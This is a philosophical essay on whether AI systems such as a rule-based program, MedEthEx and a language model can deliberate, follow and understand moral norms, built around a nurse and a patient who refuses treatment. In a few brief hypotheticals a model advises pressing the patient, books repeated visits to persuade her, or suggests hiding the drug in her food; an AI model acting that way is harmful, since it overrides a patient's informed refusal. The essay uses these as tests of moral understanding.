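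Deliberation looks more like addition, because weighing considerations doesn't seem to require any particular material. The nurse can do it in her head or in two columns on a sheet of paper, and a hospital ethics committee can do it without having a brain of its own. In each case, the woman's grasp of the risk counts towards accepting, the likely harm counts towards trying again, more serious harm counts for more, and the balance determines what the carer does. If states in a computer combine in the same way, a functionalist will say that the computer is weighing considerations.

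One can object that even the calculator doesn't add. Searle observed that when a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2", it has no idea that "4" means 4. Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add; people add by using them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* similarly explains that on the weak AI view a computer's calculation is only "as-if". Someone might think so because a circuit's voltages may not determine which operation it computes. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It computes "and" if "high" stands for "true", but "or" if "low" does.

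MedEthEx can be relabelled in the same way. Its principle compares two options on three numbers, which stand for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. If they stood for quietness, price and durability instead, the program would recommend a kettle by going through exactly the same steps as it did for the woman.

Denying that calculators add is hard to defend, and an opponent of machine deliberation doesn't have to do it. Searle himself grants that his adding machine has calculating capacities, but says it has no intentionality. The opponent can accept that addition works on numerals whatever they count, and argue that deliberation is different. On this view, deliberating about this woman requires having thoughts about her and treating her understanding as a reason, and a process that could equally well be about something else does neither.

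The functionalist needs two premises. The first is that the right organization is enough for a system to deliberate, and for its deliberation to be *about* the patient. The second is that this particular system has that organization. To show that no program can deliberate, an opponent has to refute the first premise by proving that no organization could supply content, even in a system with cameras and a history, and the Chinese room argument does not prove this.

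The rulebook program doesn't satisfy the functionalist's second premise, and in this woman's case neither does MedEthEx, because neither weighs her autonomy against the harm when it runs. The reinforcement learner doesn't satisfy it either, because it only looks up two stored values. The language model might satisfy it, but we can't tell from its verdict alone.

Even if functionalists are right that simulating deliberation is deliberating, it doesn't follow that the system understands moral norms. A calculator adds without understanding addition. If deliberating is like adding, a system could deliberate about a refusal without understanding why it matters.

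### What the machine's states are about

Searle holds that everything in a computer, like the note on the woman's chart, has only the derived intentionality that people give it. This is plausible for the two older systems. MedEthEx's third number is about autonomy because the user had autonomy in mind when entering it. Likewise, the rulebook program's norm, O¬Press(w), means that the carer *ought* not to try again only because logicians chose O to stand for "ought".

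The language model is a harder case. Some philosophers hold that a state gets its content from its causal connections to other states of the same system. On this view, the model's word "refusal" may have content of its own, because reading it as "kettle" would make nonsense of what the model writes about consent, courts and nurses. Searle would say that connections between symbols are just more form. Others require causal connections to the things themselves, and the model is connected to actual refusals mostly through what people have written about them. Dennett thinks that all intentionality is derived, including the nurse's, because attributing beliefs to someone is a way of predicting what they will do. If he is right, the lack of original intentionality cannot be what separates the model from the nurse.

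According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that natural selection and learning produce states with genuine content. On this view, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled a molecule-for-molecule copy of you, the copy would have no beliefs, because it would have no history. Most artificial systems would lack genuine content for the same reason. But his account seems to allow an artificial system to have original intentionality if it acquires the right history by learning.

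Training might supply that history for a norm. Suppose some internal state of the language model tends to be active when a patient understands what she is refusing. Annotators prefer answers that accept such refusals, so training strengthens the state's influence on the answer "accept". The state now has that influence *because* it occurred with informed refusals. We could then say that its function is to indicate informed refusals, and that its activation is an error in the case of the patient who has confused her drugs. A stuck thermometer also fails to perform its function, but that function came from an engineer, while the state's would have come from learning.

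This account has two problems. First, the model was trained on descriptions of patients rather than on patients, so the state's function may be to indicate that *the text describes her as informed*. Second, the reward came from annotators, so what the model learned as "the carer ought to accept" may amount to "annotators like 'accept'". The two lead to different answers only where the annotators were wrong or were rewarding something else, such as a kind tone. A nurse's moral education starts in much the same way, with the approval of parents and teachers, but she can later conclude that her teachers were wrong about a patient and give a reason. A history of reward doesn't by itself show that a trained system can do this. If it could, it would be much harder to maintain that its "ought" means only what its trainers approve of.

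### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues from how language models produce their answers that they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. He holds that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", the agency of someone whose actions express commitments that they can answer for. This agency requires two things, which together make up the free will that matters for responsibility: original intentionality, which he calls intrinsic, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. Keshet argues that language models have neither.

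In arguing for that conclusion about responsibility, Keshet claims that randomly selecting a token is not choosing. He adds that writing a chain of thought first does not make it a choice, because each step comes from the same statistical process. The model may compare several candidate answers and keep the most consistent one, but it doesn't recognize any of them as supported by reasons.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. When a model that samples tells one carer "accept" and another "try again" about the same woman, nothing about her explains the difference. But developers can make the model always pick the most probable token. It will then answer "accept" every time, and Keshet would not say that it had started to choose. So the sampling isn't what disqualifies it. A nurse who deliberates, finds the case evenly balanced and tosses a coin has still deliberated. In the model,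 any weighing has to happen before the sampling, in the computation that made "accept" more probable.

Keshet's case therefore rests on his claim that the computation follows statistical patterns *rather than* reasons. He supports it with Searle's argument and with the symbol grounding problem, Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. He also says that the training objective captures regularities in language and not meaning. But he describes training only as next-token prediction, leaving out the later stage in which developers reward preferred answers. And a computation can follow statistical patterns while responding to reasons. A complete description of the nurse's neurons wouldn't mention reasons either. If the model reverses its verdict when told that the woman has confused her drugs, it may be responding to a reason or to a familiar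 phrase, and only further tests could show which.

Keshet answers four objections. One comes from Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs. Keshet replies that useful predictions do not show that the system has beliefs, which is fair unless Dennett is right that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. To functionalists, he replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This reply works better against behaviourists, because functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. He largely agrees with compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even if it is caused, provided that it has the right kind of cause, such as a mechanism that responds to reasons. But he denies that language models have such a mechanism, which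 is the point in dispute.

The remaining objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may assert that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. This is his best point. If a nurse says one day that an informed refusal settles the matter, and the next day presses an informed patient who has refused, she owes her colleagues an explanation. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier commitment to answer for. But a nurse who lost her memory every night could still deliberate about the patient in front of her. Lack of commitment is therefore a good reason not to hold a model responsible, but a much weaker reason to deny that it deliberates.

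### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004) set the mind aside altogether in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an approach they call "mind-less morality". It relies on a *level of abstraction*, the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing a system. According to Behdadi and Munthe, they count a system as an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A moral agent is an agent whose actions can do good or evil. It is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold set on the observed features, and evil if any action violates that threshold.

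On the ward, the observed features might be the cases and the verdicts, and the threshold might be that the system never advises pressing a patient whose refusal is informed. A single lapse would then make the system evil, which seems harsh for software. Whether the language model is an agent depends on what the observer can see. A carer who tells it about a new consent policy in the morning sees it handle the afternoon's cases differently, as if its rules had changed. An engineer who can observe the weights sees that they are unchanged and that only the input is longer. This is not a problem for Floridi and Sanders, who hold that agency is always relative to a level of abstraction.

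They say that they want to avoid the question of mental states and that their approach complements the traditional one, so the obvious objection, that they have changed the subject, is unfair to their paper. It is a good objection to anyone who cites them to show that a machine understands its norms. The nurse with the Chinese rulebook takes in slips and sends out verdicts. If the book also had instructions for starting work unprompted and for revising the rules, she and the book together could meet all three conditions and never cross the threshold, while nobody in the room knew that a patient had refused anything.

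But *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents. With the method, an observer could choose a level that includes what the system draws on to reach its verdict. At that level, a rulebook that only lists an answer for every possible case would look quite different from a system that works out its answer from what the patient understands and what may happen to her, even if the two gave the same answer for every patient.

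## Whether the system follows a norm or only conforms to it

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, including children who would never notice if he overcharged them. His reason is that an honest reputation is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not *from* duty. He would act from duty if he charged the fair price because he owed it to his customers.

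A nurse who accepts the woman's refusal of the antibiotic could be like this shopkeeper. She may accept it only because her shift ends in ten minutes, and would have gone back in to press the patient if she'd had an hour to spare. Or she may accept it because the patient knows the risk and the decision is hers. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) draws a similar line, although it follows Aristotle rather than Kant. A kind person acts kindly because the situation requires it, and someone who needs a further incentive, such as a good reputation, isn't showing kindness. McDowell also excludes blind instinct from virtue. We call a lioness brave for defending her cubs, but she isn't brave in the strict sense, because she isn't aware of any requirement to defend them.

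The rulebook program resembles the lioness more than the shopkeeper, since it has no shift to finish or reputation to protect. It may lack awareness of the requirement. Kant held that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *conception* of a law. Before we can ask whether a trained system does that, we have to say which law it has a conception of, which is difficult even for people.

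### Plus, quus and the patient of eighty-four

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents the difficulty with a sum. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that if you want to go on as before, you should answer 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
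x quus y = 5, otherwise

The suggestion is mad, but what fact about you makes it false? Your past sums fit quus as well as plus, since they all used smaller numbers. You might reply that you have always used a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. The sceptic answers that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. He is asking what made it true that you meant plus, not how you know that you did, and he claims that even an omniscient being who looked into your mind would find nothing there that made it true.

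Now suppose that developers train a system on three refusals. All the patients are competent and know the risk, and the approved answer is always "accept". Two rules fit these cases equally well, but they disagree about a fourth patient, whom the system has not seen:

| Patient | Treatment refused | Rule A: respect competent refusals | Rule B: respect competent refusals from patients under 80, and press the rest |
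|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 | Antibiotic | Accept | Accept |
| Man of 51 | Knee operation | Accept | Accept |
| Man of 72 | Dialysis | Accept | Accept |
| Woman of 84 (unseen) | Hip operation | Accept | Try again |

Rule B is less far-fetched than quus, because people do take old patients' refusals less seriously. Asking the system which rule it follows won't settle the question, because it may write "I respect a competent patient's refusal" and yet apply the word "competent" only to patients under eighty, just as someone who says "count" may mean "quount".

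For the rulebook program, one could point to the line of code that states the rule. Kripke considered this answer too. Code is just more symbols, and whether a machine runs it correctly depends on what the designer meant by the symbols. If a damaged chip made the program press everyone over eighty, we would say it had broken down, because its programmer intended no such exception. But the programmer's intention determines the program's rule only if something determines what the programmer meant. We cannot even appeal to a programmer's intention in this way for a trained system, because its developers may have hoped it would learn Rule A, but they did not write its weights to carry out that rule.

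### Dispositions and mistakes

A natural answer is that the system's rule is the one that fits what it would do as well as what it has done. If the system is given the case of the eighty-four-year-old woman and accepts her refusal, it wasn't following Rule B. This answer suits a neural network better than it suits a person, because the network's weights and input fix the probability of every possible answer, and an engineer can run the same case a thousand times without tiring the network or teaching it anything.

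But dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose the system accepts every competent refusal except when a long discharge summary comes before the case, and then it advises trying again. We would like to say that it follows Rule A and sometimes misapplies it, just as someone who tends to forget to carry the one still means addition by "plus". Yet its behaviour perfectly fits a different rule: "respect competent refusals unless there is a long discharge summary." If its rule is whatever fits its dispositions, then that is its rule, and it could never make a mistake. A complete description of what a system would do leaves out what it *should* do by its own rule, and without that there is no difference between breaking a rule and following an odd one.

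If we count only what the system would do in good conditions, such as when the case is short and clear, we can't define those conditions as the ones in which it applies Rule A correctly. That would assume the rule we are trying to identify. Dretske's appeal to a history of learning allows for mistakes, but the three training cases rewarded Rule A and Rule B equally, so we can't tell from this history which one the system learned.

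Looking at the mechanism is more promising. Suppose part of the network registers whether the patient is competent and influences the verdict, and a long text merely weakens its signal. Then it is reasonable to call the resulting bad advice a mistake. If the network instead computes its verdict from competence and age together, it is reasonable to say that age is part of its rule.

A determined sceptic can also redescribe the mechanism, but he can do the same with the nurse's brain. Her twenty years of accepting refusals are finite, and so is the system's training. So Kripke's argument gives us no reason to deny that machines in particular follow norms. If something does settle which rule the nurse follows, we can ask whether a machine could have it too.

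### Answering for what one says

Kripke's own solution is that nothing about a person considered alone makes her mean plus. We say she means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed much fuller social accounts of norms.

Sellars argued that a child can't start to speak by obeying rules, because she would already need a language to understand them. Instead, adults who know the rules correct her until she speaks as she should. Her speech then conforms to the rules, and not by accident, because the adults who shaped it were following them. But she doesn't follow them herself until she can use them to criticize what she and others say. A language model seems at least to conform in this way. Unlike the infusion pump that jams at the right moment, the model answers "accept" partly because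 annotators who cared about patients' refusals preferred that answer.

For Brandom, the child still has to acquire a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. When a nurse asserts that the woman understands the risk, she undertakes a *commitment*. She must accept what follows from the claim, such as that it would be wrong to press the woman, and defend it if someone asks. She has an *entitlement* to the claim as long as she can defend it. If a colleague replies that the woman thinks these are the tablets that once made her sick, and the nurse has no answer, the nurse loses her entitlement to both the claim and the conclusion she drew from it. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. A trainer can get a parrot to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a person would, but the parrot isn't following the norms for the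 word, because it doesn't treat "that's red" as a reason to say "that's coloured" or to deny "that's green".

This account allows for mistakes. A nurse who presses the woman of eighty-four is mistaken if her colleagues can properly challenge her and she has no good answer, whatever she was disposed to do. That leaves the question of who decides which challenges are proper. According to the philosopher Marie McGinn, McDowell rejects the view that a community's responses determine what is correct in a new case. He thinks it conflicts with our ordinary belief that the correct use of a concept does not depend on our approval, and destroys the idea of meaning something by a word. The objection is especially serious for moral norms, since pressing patients over eighty wouldn't become right just because everyone on the ward did it. Brandom tries to avoid the problem by giving nobody the final say,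 not even the majority. Each participant distinguishes what the others take to be correct from what is correct, so one nurse can challenge the whole ward.

### Can anyone hold a language model to its word?

In July 2026, Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, used Brandom's account to argue that language models undertake no commitments at all. He also draws on Wittgenstein's notion of a *language game*, an activity such as giving orders or asking for consent, in which words have their meaning through shared standards of use. Conversation with a language model, he argues, is a new kind of language game in which the humans do all the normative work. He gives three conditions, which on the ward would come to this:

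- Only the carer judges whether "accept her refusal" is correct.
- Only the carer and the hospital answer for acting on it.
- The advice has no standing until somebody takes it up.

If the advice is wrong, it is wrong by the carer's standards. It isn't the model's mistake, because the model made no commitment it could break.

Fenoglio holds that this would be true of any model, however capable. To undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlements. Behaviour alone can't show that a system occupies such a position, so no benchmark could settle the matter. He extends this view to models that talk to one another, whose conventions count as norms only through human uptake at some stage. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of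 their own.

He is plainly right about accountability. If a carer bullies the woman on the model's advice, the hospital, not the model, has to apologize. But one might say on the model's behalf that there is no such clear case for his view of commitment within a single conversation.

 

Suppose the model tells a carer that an informed refusal settles the matter, and an hour later advises her to press an eighty-four-year-old woman to accept a hip operation she has refused. If the carer points out the conflict, the model may withdraw the later advice or explain why the hip operation is different. It may also point out when the carer contradicts herself. If its answers are poor, the hospital can stop consulting it about refusals. It then loses its entitlement to advise on them, though nothing suggests that this matters to the model.

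Fenoglio would reply that the carer is still keeping the score and merely treats the model's text as a commitment. But then something beyond challenge and response must distinguish a real commitment from text treated as one. If the model must bear the consequences, the condition seems to concern responsibility rather than following a norm. If others must recognize the model, they can withhold that recognition unfairly. American slave states did not let enslaved people testify against white people in court, yet enslaved people followed norms as well as anyone. A defender can say that enslaved people had standing among themselves, but they had it because they could assess one another's reasons, and whether a model can do that depends on more than its position.

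So a carer can hold a language model to what it has written in the limited sense that her challenge can change its later claims. The effect usually lasts no longer than the conversation. After that, only the hospital or the developer can answer for what the model wrote.

### Norms that no rulebook contains

McDowell denies that a mature moral outlook consists of rules like "Respect a competent patient's refusal." He argues that however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will in some cases strike even their author as wrong, and not necessarily because she has changed her mind. Even with "informed" added to its norm, for example, the rulebook program would accept a refusal from a patient who understands everything but refuses only because her son has told her to.

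McDowell also denies that a virtuous person reaches a judgement by balancing reasons. When courage requires someone to stay, the danger is *silenced*, which means that in that situation it is no reason to leave, rather than a reason that others outweigh. A good nurse who is sure that a refusal is informed and free may likewise see the benefit of the tablets as no reason to press the patient to take them. MedEthEx's threshold for fully autonomous refusals has a similar effect, so a written rule can reproduce silencing. But McDowell would say that no rule could fully replace the user's judgement about which refusals reach the threshold.

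Some opponents of autonomous weapons have turned uncodifiability into an argument against moral machines:

1. No exhaustive list of principles can capture moral judgement.
2. A computer can only carry out a list of step-by-step instructions.
3. Therefore a computer cannot replicate moral judgement.

The argument works against the rulebook program, whose instructions are moral principles, but not against a language model, whose instructions tell the computer how to multiply numbers. McDowell's target is a universal principle that could serve as a premise in a deduction, such as "accept every informed refusal". A model's hundred billion weights are not such a principle, even if together they fix how it will respond to every case and so could be called a moral code that nobody can read. If any finite physical arrangement counted as a code, the nurse's brain would count as one too.

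The philosopher Joris Graff argues that learning does not solve the problem. *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024) draws on McDowell and others to describe moral sensitivity, an uncodified skill of recognizing which features of a situation matter morally and how. Graff thinks fixed rules are too rigid for this, and that systems trained on examples may generalize from them in the wrong way. They lack what Wittgenstein called a *form of life*, the shared activities and reactions that enable a child to see what an example illustrates. Rule B is this kind of bad generalization. Nobody has to tell a trainee nurse that the examples were not about the patients' ages, because she has grandparents and knows how it feels when people talk down to her.

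A language model has no grandparents, but its training text includes much writing by people who do, and by old patients who complain that doctors ignored them. How far this makes up for not sharing their lives is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. Graff allows that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less.

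The meanings of moral words raise a related problem. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that designers face a trilemma, which he illustrates with GenEth:

- They can give moral words strict definitions. If "competent" means scoring at least 24 on a test of memory, the system will press a woman who scores 23 and knows exactly what she wants.
- They can let the system interpret the words flexibly. "Respect her autonomy" might then come to mean respecting what she would choose if she were perfectly rational, which could justify pressing almost anyone.
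- They can let it learn the meanings from human behaviour. It will then probably copy our moral failures, including the way we treat the old, and perhaps magnify them.

Learning is less dangerous for a language model than Arvan suggests, because developers also train it on the answers that people approve of, and people often disapprove of what they themselves do. But annotators disagree about what autonomy is, so the problem of interpretation remains. Arvan thinks that humans solve it by imagining possible pasts and futures and negotiating over how to read a principle. He thinks machines with similar processes could do this more reliably than we do. If he is right about humans, the system would have to take part in new negotiations as well as learn the results of past ones.

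### Being able to reject the norm

Someone who takes part in such a negotiation may conclude that a norm is mistaken. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a machine could not endorse a moral norm unless it were also able to reject it. He imagines MU14, a maintenance robot at a military base. Frank, a slightly drunk colleague, is blocking a doorway and refuses to move. MU14 has a built-in taser, and its reasoning involves three beliefs:

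- Belief A: tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
- Belief B: tasering him would be morally wrong.
- Belief C: it is good to accept belief B as a valid reason against acting on belief A.

Belief C is the endorsement. If MU14 held back only because its owners might dismantle it, it would be like Kant's shopkeeper. Podschwadek does not require these beliefs to be conscious or free from physical causes, only to play the role that beliefs play in human reasoning. But a machine that can form belief C can also give it up. Since moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict, a capable machine might find good reasons to stop treating them as a guide. A manufacturer could try to prevent this by blocking all reflection on the rules. Podschwadek says the resulting machine would be a good moral agent only in the sense that a sharp knife is a good knife.

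Podschwadek asks what would make a machine worthy of moral praise, and his condition is too strong for merely following a norm. A trainee nurse can follow the consent policy without having any view on whether it is justified. His condition is more plausible for acting *from* duty, but even there it needs qualification. An experienced nurse may be so convinced that pressing an informed patient is wrong that she could not bring herself to do it. Her respect for patients is still her own, provided she holds the conviction for reasons and would have given it up if those reasons had turned out to be bad.

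A language model may have the opposite problem. If it abandons the norm because a carer repeats herself or sounds annoyed, it can reject the norm, but not in the way endorsement requires, which is to give way to good arguments and resist bad ones. Developers also have good safety reasons to train models to keep some norms whatever the user argues. A model trained this way might never press an informed patient, but on Podschwadek's view it still would not endorse the norm it obeyed.

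## What understanding a moral norm requires

A trainee asks the ward sister whether she should go back and press a patient who has refused an antibiotic. The sister says that would be wrong. She is right, and the trainee has good reason to trust her, so the trainee now knows that pressing this patient would be wrong, but not why. If the sister adds "because it's her decision", the trainee can repeat that reason along with the verdict. But when another patient refuses a drug because she has mixed up her medicines, the trainee can't tell whether that refusal is the patient's own decision in the same sense.

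The philosopher Alison Hills uses a case like the following in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Mary tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But she couldn't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers keep in better conditions. Hills concludes that Eleanor doesn't grasp the reason, even though she can repeat it.

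Almost all of a language model's evidence about morality is testimony, since it comes from what people wrote or which answers they preferred. This doesn't by itself show that the model lacks moral understanding. *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (Croce 2019) notes that philosophers still dispute whether testimony can pass on moral understanding. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (Hills 2015) says that trusting others is crucial to moral education, because a learner has to start from some moral claims. Hills judges whether the learner understands by what they can do afterwards.

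### Six abilities

Here p stands for a moral verdict and q for the reason it is true. According to Hills, someone who understands why p is true judges that p is true, judges that q is the reason, and has six abilities. In the woman's case, p is "it would be wrong to press her" and q is "she understands what she is refusing, and the decision is hers". For the patient who has confused her drugs, p′ is "the carer should go back to her" and q′ is "she is refusing because she has mistaken this drug for another".

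| Ability | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of p | The system sees that the explanation would collapse if nobody had told her the risk | It repeats the explanation and adds that it would hold either way |
| Explain p in its own words | "She has set the risk against her faith, and going back would tell her that her answer didn't count" | It writes "respect for autonomy" and, when the carer asks what that means here, writes it again |
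| Draw p from q | From the facts alone, it concludes that the carer should not press her | It recommends another visit because antibiotics work |
| Draw p′ from q′ | It concludes that the carer should go back and clear up the mistake | It answers "accept", because this patient is competent too |
| Supply q, given p | From her whole chart, it picks out her grasp of what she is refusing | It cites the mildness of the likely complications |
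| Supply q′, given p′ | It picks out the confusion between the drugs | It says that the antibiotic would do her good |

The failures in the last two rows are easy to miss because the system's statements are true and sound relevant. But mild complications can't explain why it is wrong to press the woman, because in one of MedEthEx's training cases the antibiotic would save the patient's life, and the ethicists still said that the carer should accept his refusal. The drug's benefit can't explain why the carer should go back to the second patient either, since the drug would benefit the first patient just as much.

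The rulebook program can infer p from q, and p′ from q′ once a programmer has added the right conditions. It can print its proof but cannot rephrase it or follow anyone else's. MedEthEx gets both verdicts right after a user has scored the options, but the reason it can give is a clause about differences between scores, which doesn't mention that the patient has mixed up her drugs. A good language model can usually write something acceptable in all six rows for these two patients, but only tests can show how well it does with less familiar ones.

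Hills separates having these abilities from exercising them. A nurse who could explain why refusals count, but who leaves the woman alone only because the doctor told her to, has moral understanding but isn't using it. The same could be true of a language model that explains consent well but writes "accept" because it goes along with whatever a patient wants.

### Julie on the ward

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) objects that Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest, caring and kind. Julie does the right thing in every situation because she responds to what matters in it. If someone asks her to explain, she shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do.

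Suppose Julie is a nurse who leaves the first woman alone, but sits down with the second and asks what happened the last time she took these tablets. Julie would do badly in the rows that require an explanation, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't understand why a refusal counts. Sliwa points out that Julie can even guide other people, by example or by asking questions that draw their attention to something they missed.

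On Sliwa's account, the capacity for moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge when one has the relevant evidence, much as colour vision is the ability to learn the colours of things by looking. People can do this through reasoning, perception, imagination or emotion, and someone who is weak in one may make up for it with another. Mary and Eleanor are in the same kind of mental state, but Mary knows more. She can distinguish many ways farming might be cruel, such as crowded stalls, the wrong food or a frightening journey to slaughter, and she knows which of them occur.

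The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, thinks Eleanor couldn't catch up just by being told more, since a student can accept every step of a proof on trust and still not see how the theorem depends on them. Sliwa answers that people don't always learn what they're told. If a doctor says that a friend died of small cell carcinoma, another doctor can rule out the other types of lung cancer, while a layperson learns little more than that it wasn't a heart attack or a car crash. This explains well why the trainee got so little out of "it's her decision". It is less convincing about the student, who may have all the concepts in the proof. Sliwa would have to say that the student still doesn't know something. The obvious candidate is how to do the next proof, and knowing that is close to what Hills means by understanding.

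Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether understanding can depend on luck. Hills imagines a pupil who happens to get the one accurate copy from a batch of bad history books, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks that the pupil understands why Stalin was evil without knowing why, because the book could easily have been wrong. Sliwa replies that "she understands why but doesn't know why" sounds like a contradiction. She adds that using an ability doesn't guarantee its usual result. Someone who looks at an apple-shaped box with a real apple hidden inside may correctly believe that there is an apple in front of her, but she doesn't see the apple. Developers could easily have trained a language model on worse text than they did. On Hills's view, that needn't count against the model's understanding, but on Sliwa's it might.

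A system that gives good verdicts but no explanations can meet Sliwa's standard more easily than Hills's. Sliwa's may be harder to meet for a language model, which is almost Julie's opposite. Sliwa grants that skill in explaining can be excellent evidence of understanding, but she requires knowledge that can guide what the agent does. If the model wrote a fine paragraph about consent and then, while managing the ward's timetable, booked a third visit to persuade the same woman, the paragraph would be poor evidence that the model knew right from wrong.

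Another difficulty for the model is that some moral knowledge may never be put into words. Before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim could know quite well how someone was wronging her but be unable to convey it fully. Sliwa also quotes George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma, where he saw the condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle and realized for the first time what it means to kill a healthy man. Orwell's readers learn something from his description, and perhaps a model can too, but Sliwa thinks no description is as rich as seeing the execution.

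### The fabric of moral life

In 2020 Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor set a much higher standard. Semler (2025) reports in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that they hold that moral agents understand "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense, the fabric of moral life".

It is understandable that they would want more than the six abilities. Suppose a system passes every test in the table and then suggests crushing the antibiotic into the woman's yoghurt. It has respected her refusal in the sense that nobody is pressing her. But anyone who understood why pressing her would be wrong would see that it is also wrong to trick her, or for the carer to ask the woman's sister to nag her. The norm about refusals is connected to norms about honesty, privacy and family, and someone who learns it in isolation hasn't learned much. A person with a body also knows what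 it is like to lie in bed, tired and ill, while someone stands over her and asks again.

Semler replies that most people would fail this standard. We often follow moral intuitions, we find our own judgements conflicting and confusing, and even philosophers struggle to work out fully coherent ethical views. Semler keeps one part of the definition, that moral understanding involves connections among reasons and actions, and makes it more precise using the abilities Hills describes.

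This is a good reply to the demand for a holistic and integrated grasp. It doesn't answer the demand for an embodied one, because people with muddled moral views still have bodies. Wallach and Vallor could also say that ordinary people do meet their standard, only imperfectly. But then a system couldn't fail merely for meeting it imperfectly, and they would need a separate argument that understanding a moral norm requires a body. The yoghurt case can test for the connections without settling whether it does, because one can ask the system about tricking the woman as easily as about pressing her.

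### All six abilities and no grasp

The nurse with the Chinese rulebook could hand out slips that deserve a pass in every row of the table, so it may seem that a system could have all six abilities without understanding anything.

The table, however, lists evidence for the abilities, not the abilities themselves. The third ability, drawing p from q, requires inference, so a rulebook that only lists answers would lack it despite a perfect record. Hills also requires that anyone who understands why p *judges* that p. Someone who thinks machines have no beliefs can therefore accept her whole account and still deny that any machine understands. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis finished that January, argues that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and lacked moral understanding, although an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. That assessment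 rests partly on empirical results, which newer models may improve on.

In a harder version of the worry, the system does draw the inferences and its states are about the two patients, yet it still grasps nothing. This version needs an account of what the system lacks. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* proposes that one appreciates a moral reason by *experiencing* it as pointing towards an action, as Huckleberry Finn may do when he helps the runaway slave Jim. If that is right, the six abilities are not enough, and understanding a norm also requires feeling. Without an account of this kind, the worry applies equally to any nurse, since her colleagues credit her with grasping the norm because of what she can do with it.

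### Having the concept of wrongness

Someone who lacks the concept of wrongness cannot judge that it would be wrong to press the woman. Semler takes having a concept to mean, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately, and suggests two conditions that make this standard more demanding.

The first is the *generality constraint*, from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, a nurse who can think that pressing the patient is wrong and lying to the patient's son is unkind can also think that pressing the patient is unkind and lying to the son is wrong. If she could apply "wrong" only to pressing patients, we would suspect that she had memorized a phrase without understanding the word.

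The rulebook program satisfies Evans's constraint in a small way, because it can combine any of its predicates with any patient's name and put its "ought" in front of the result. But it has only a handful of predicates, and none for reading a patient's letters. A language model can recombine words about almost any part of human life. The constraint applies to thoughts, though, not sentences, so this ability shows that the model has the concept only if its sentences express thoughts.

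The other condition is the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones. Psychologists often test for it by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Suppose visitors have to leave a hospital ward by eight. If the manager changes the rule to nine, staying until half past eight becomes all right. But it would still be wrong for staff to bully patients into taking their tablets, even if the manager allowed it.

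Hospital policies mix the two kinds. A consent policy may require staff to respect an informed refusal and also to record it on a particular form. Suppose the woman has said no clearly, in front of two nurses, but nobody has filled in the form. A system that advises pressing her to agree because "no valid refusal exists" has mistaken the form for what makes her refusal count. Cases like this test a language model better than the textbook examples, which were probably in its training data. Some philosophers would add that one can't fully have the concept of wrongness without moral emotions, which would be a much stricter requirement.

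### A sense of justice

The political philosopher John Rawls held that two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, make someone a full and equal member of society. The sense of justice is the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act *from* them and not merely in accordance with them. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) treat the sense of justice as a general capacity to judge and act in the light of moral norms. They argue that a system without sentience, meaning one that has no experiences at all, could have this capacity.

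On their account, understanding the principles means knowing what the principles require and the general beliefs that justify them. Rawls expected all citizens to learn this at school, so it can't be very difficult. Applying the principles means reaching reasonable judgements about particular cases. Both are cognitive tasks, and neither seems to require any experience.

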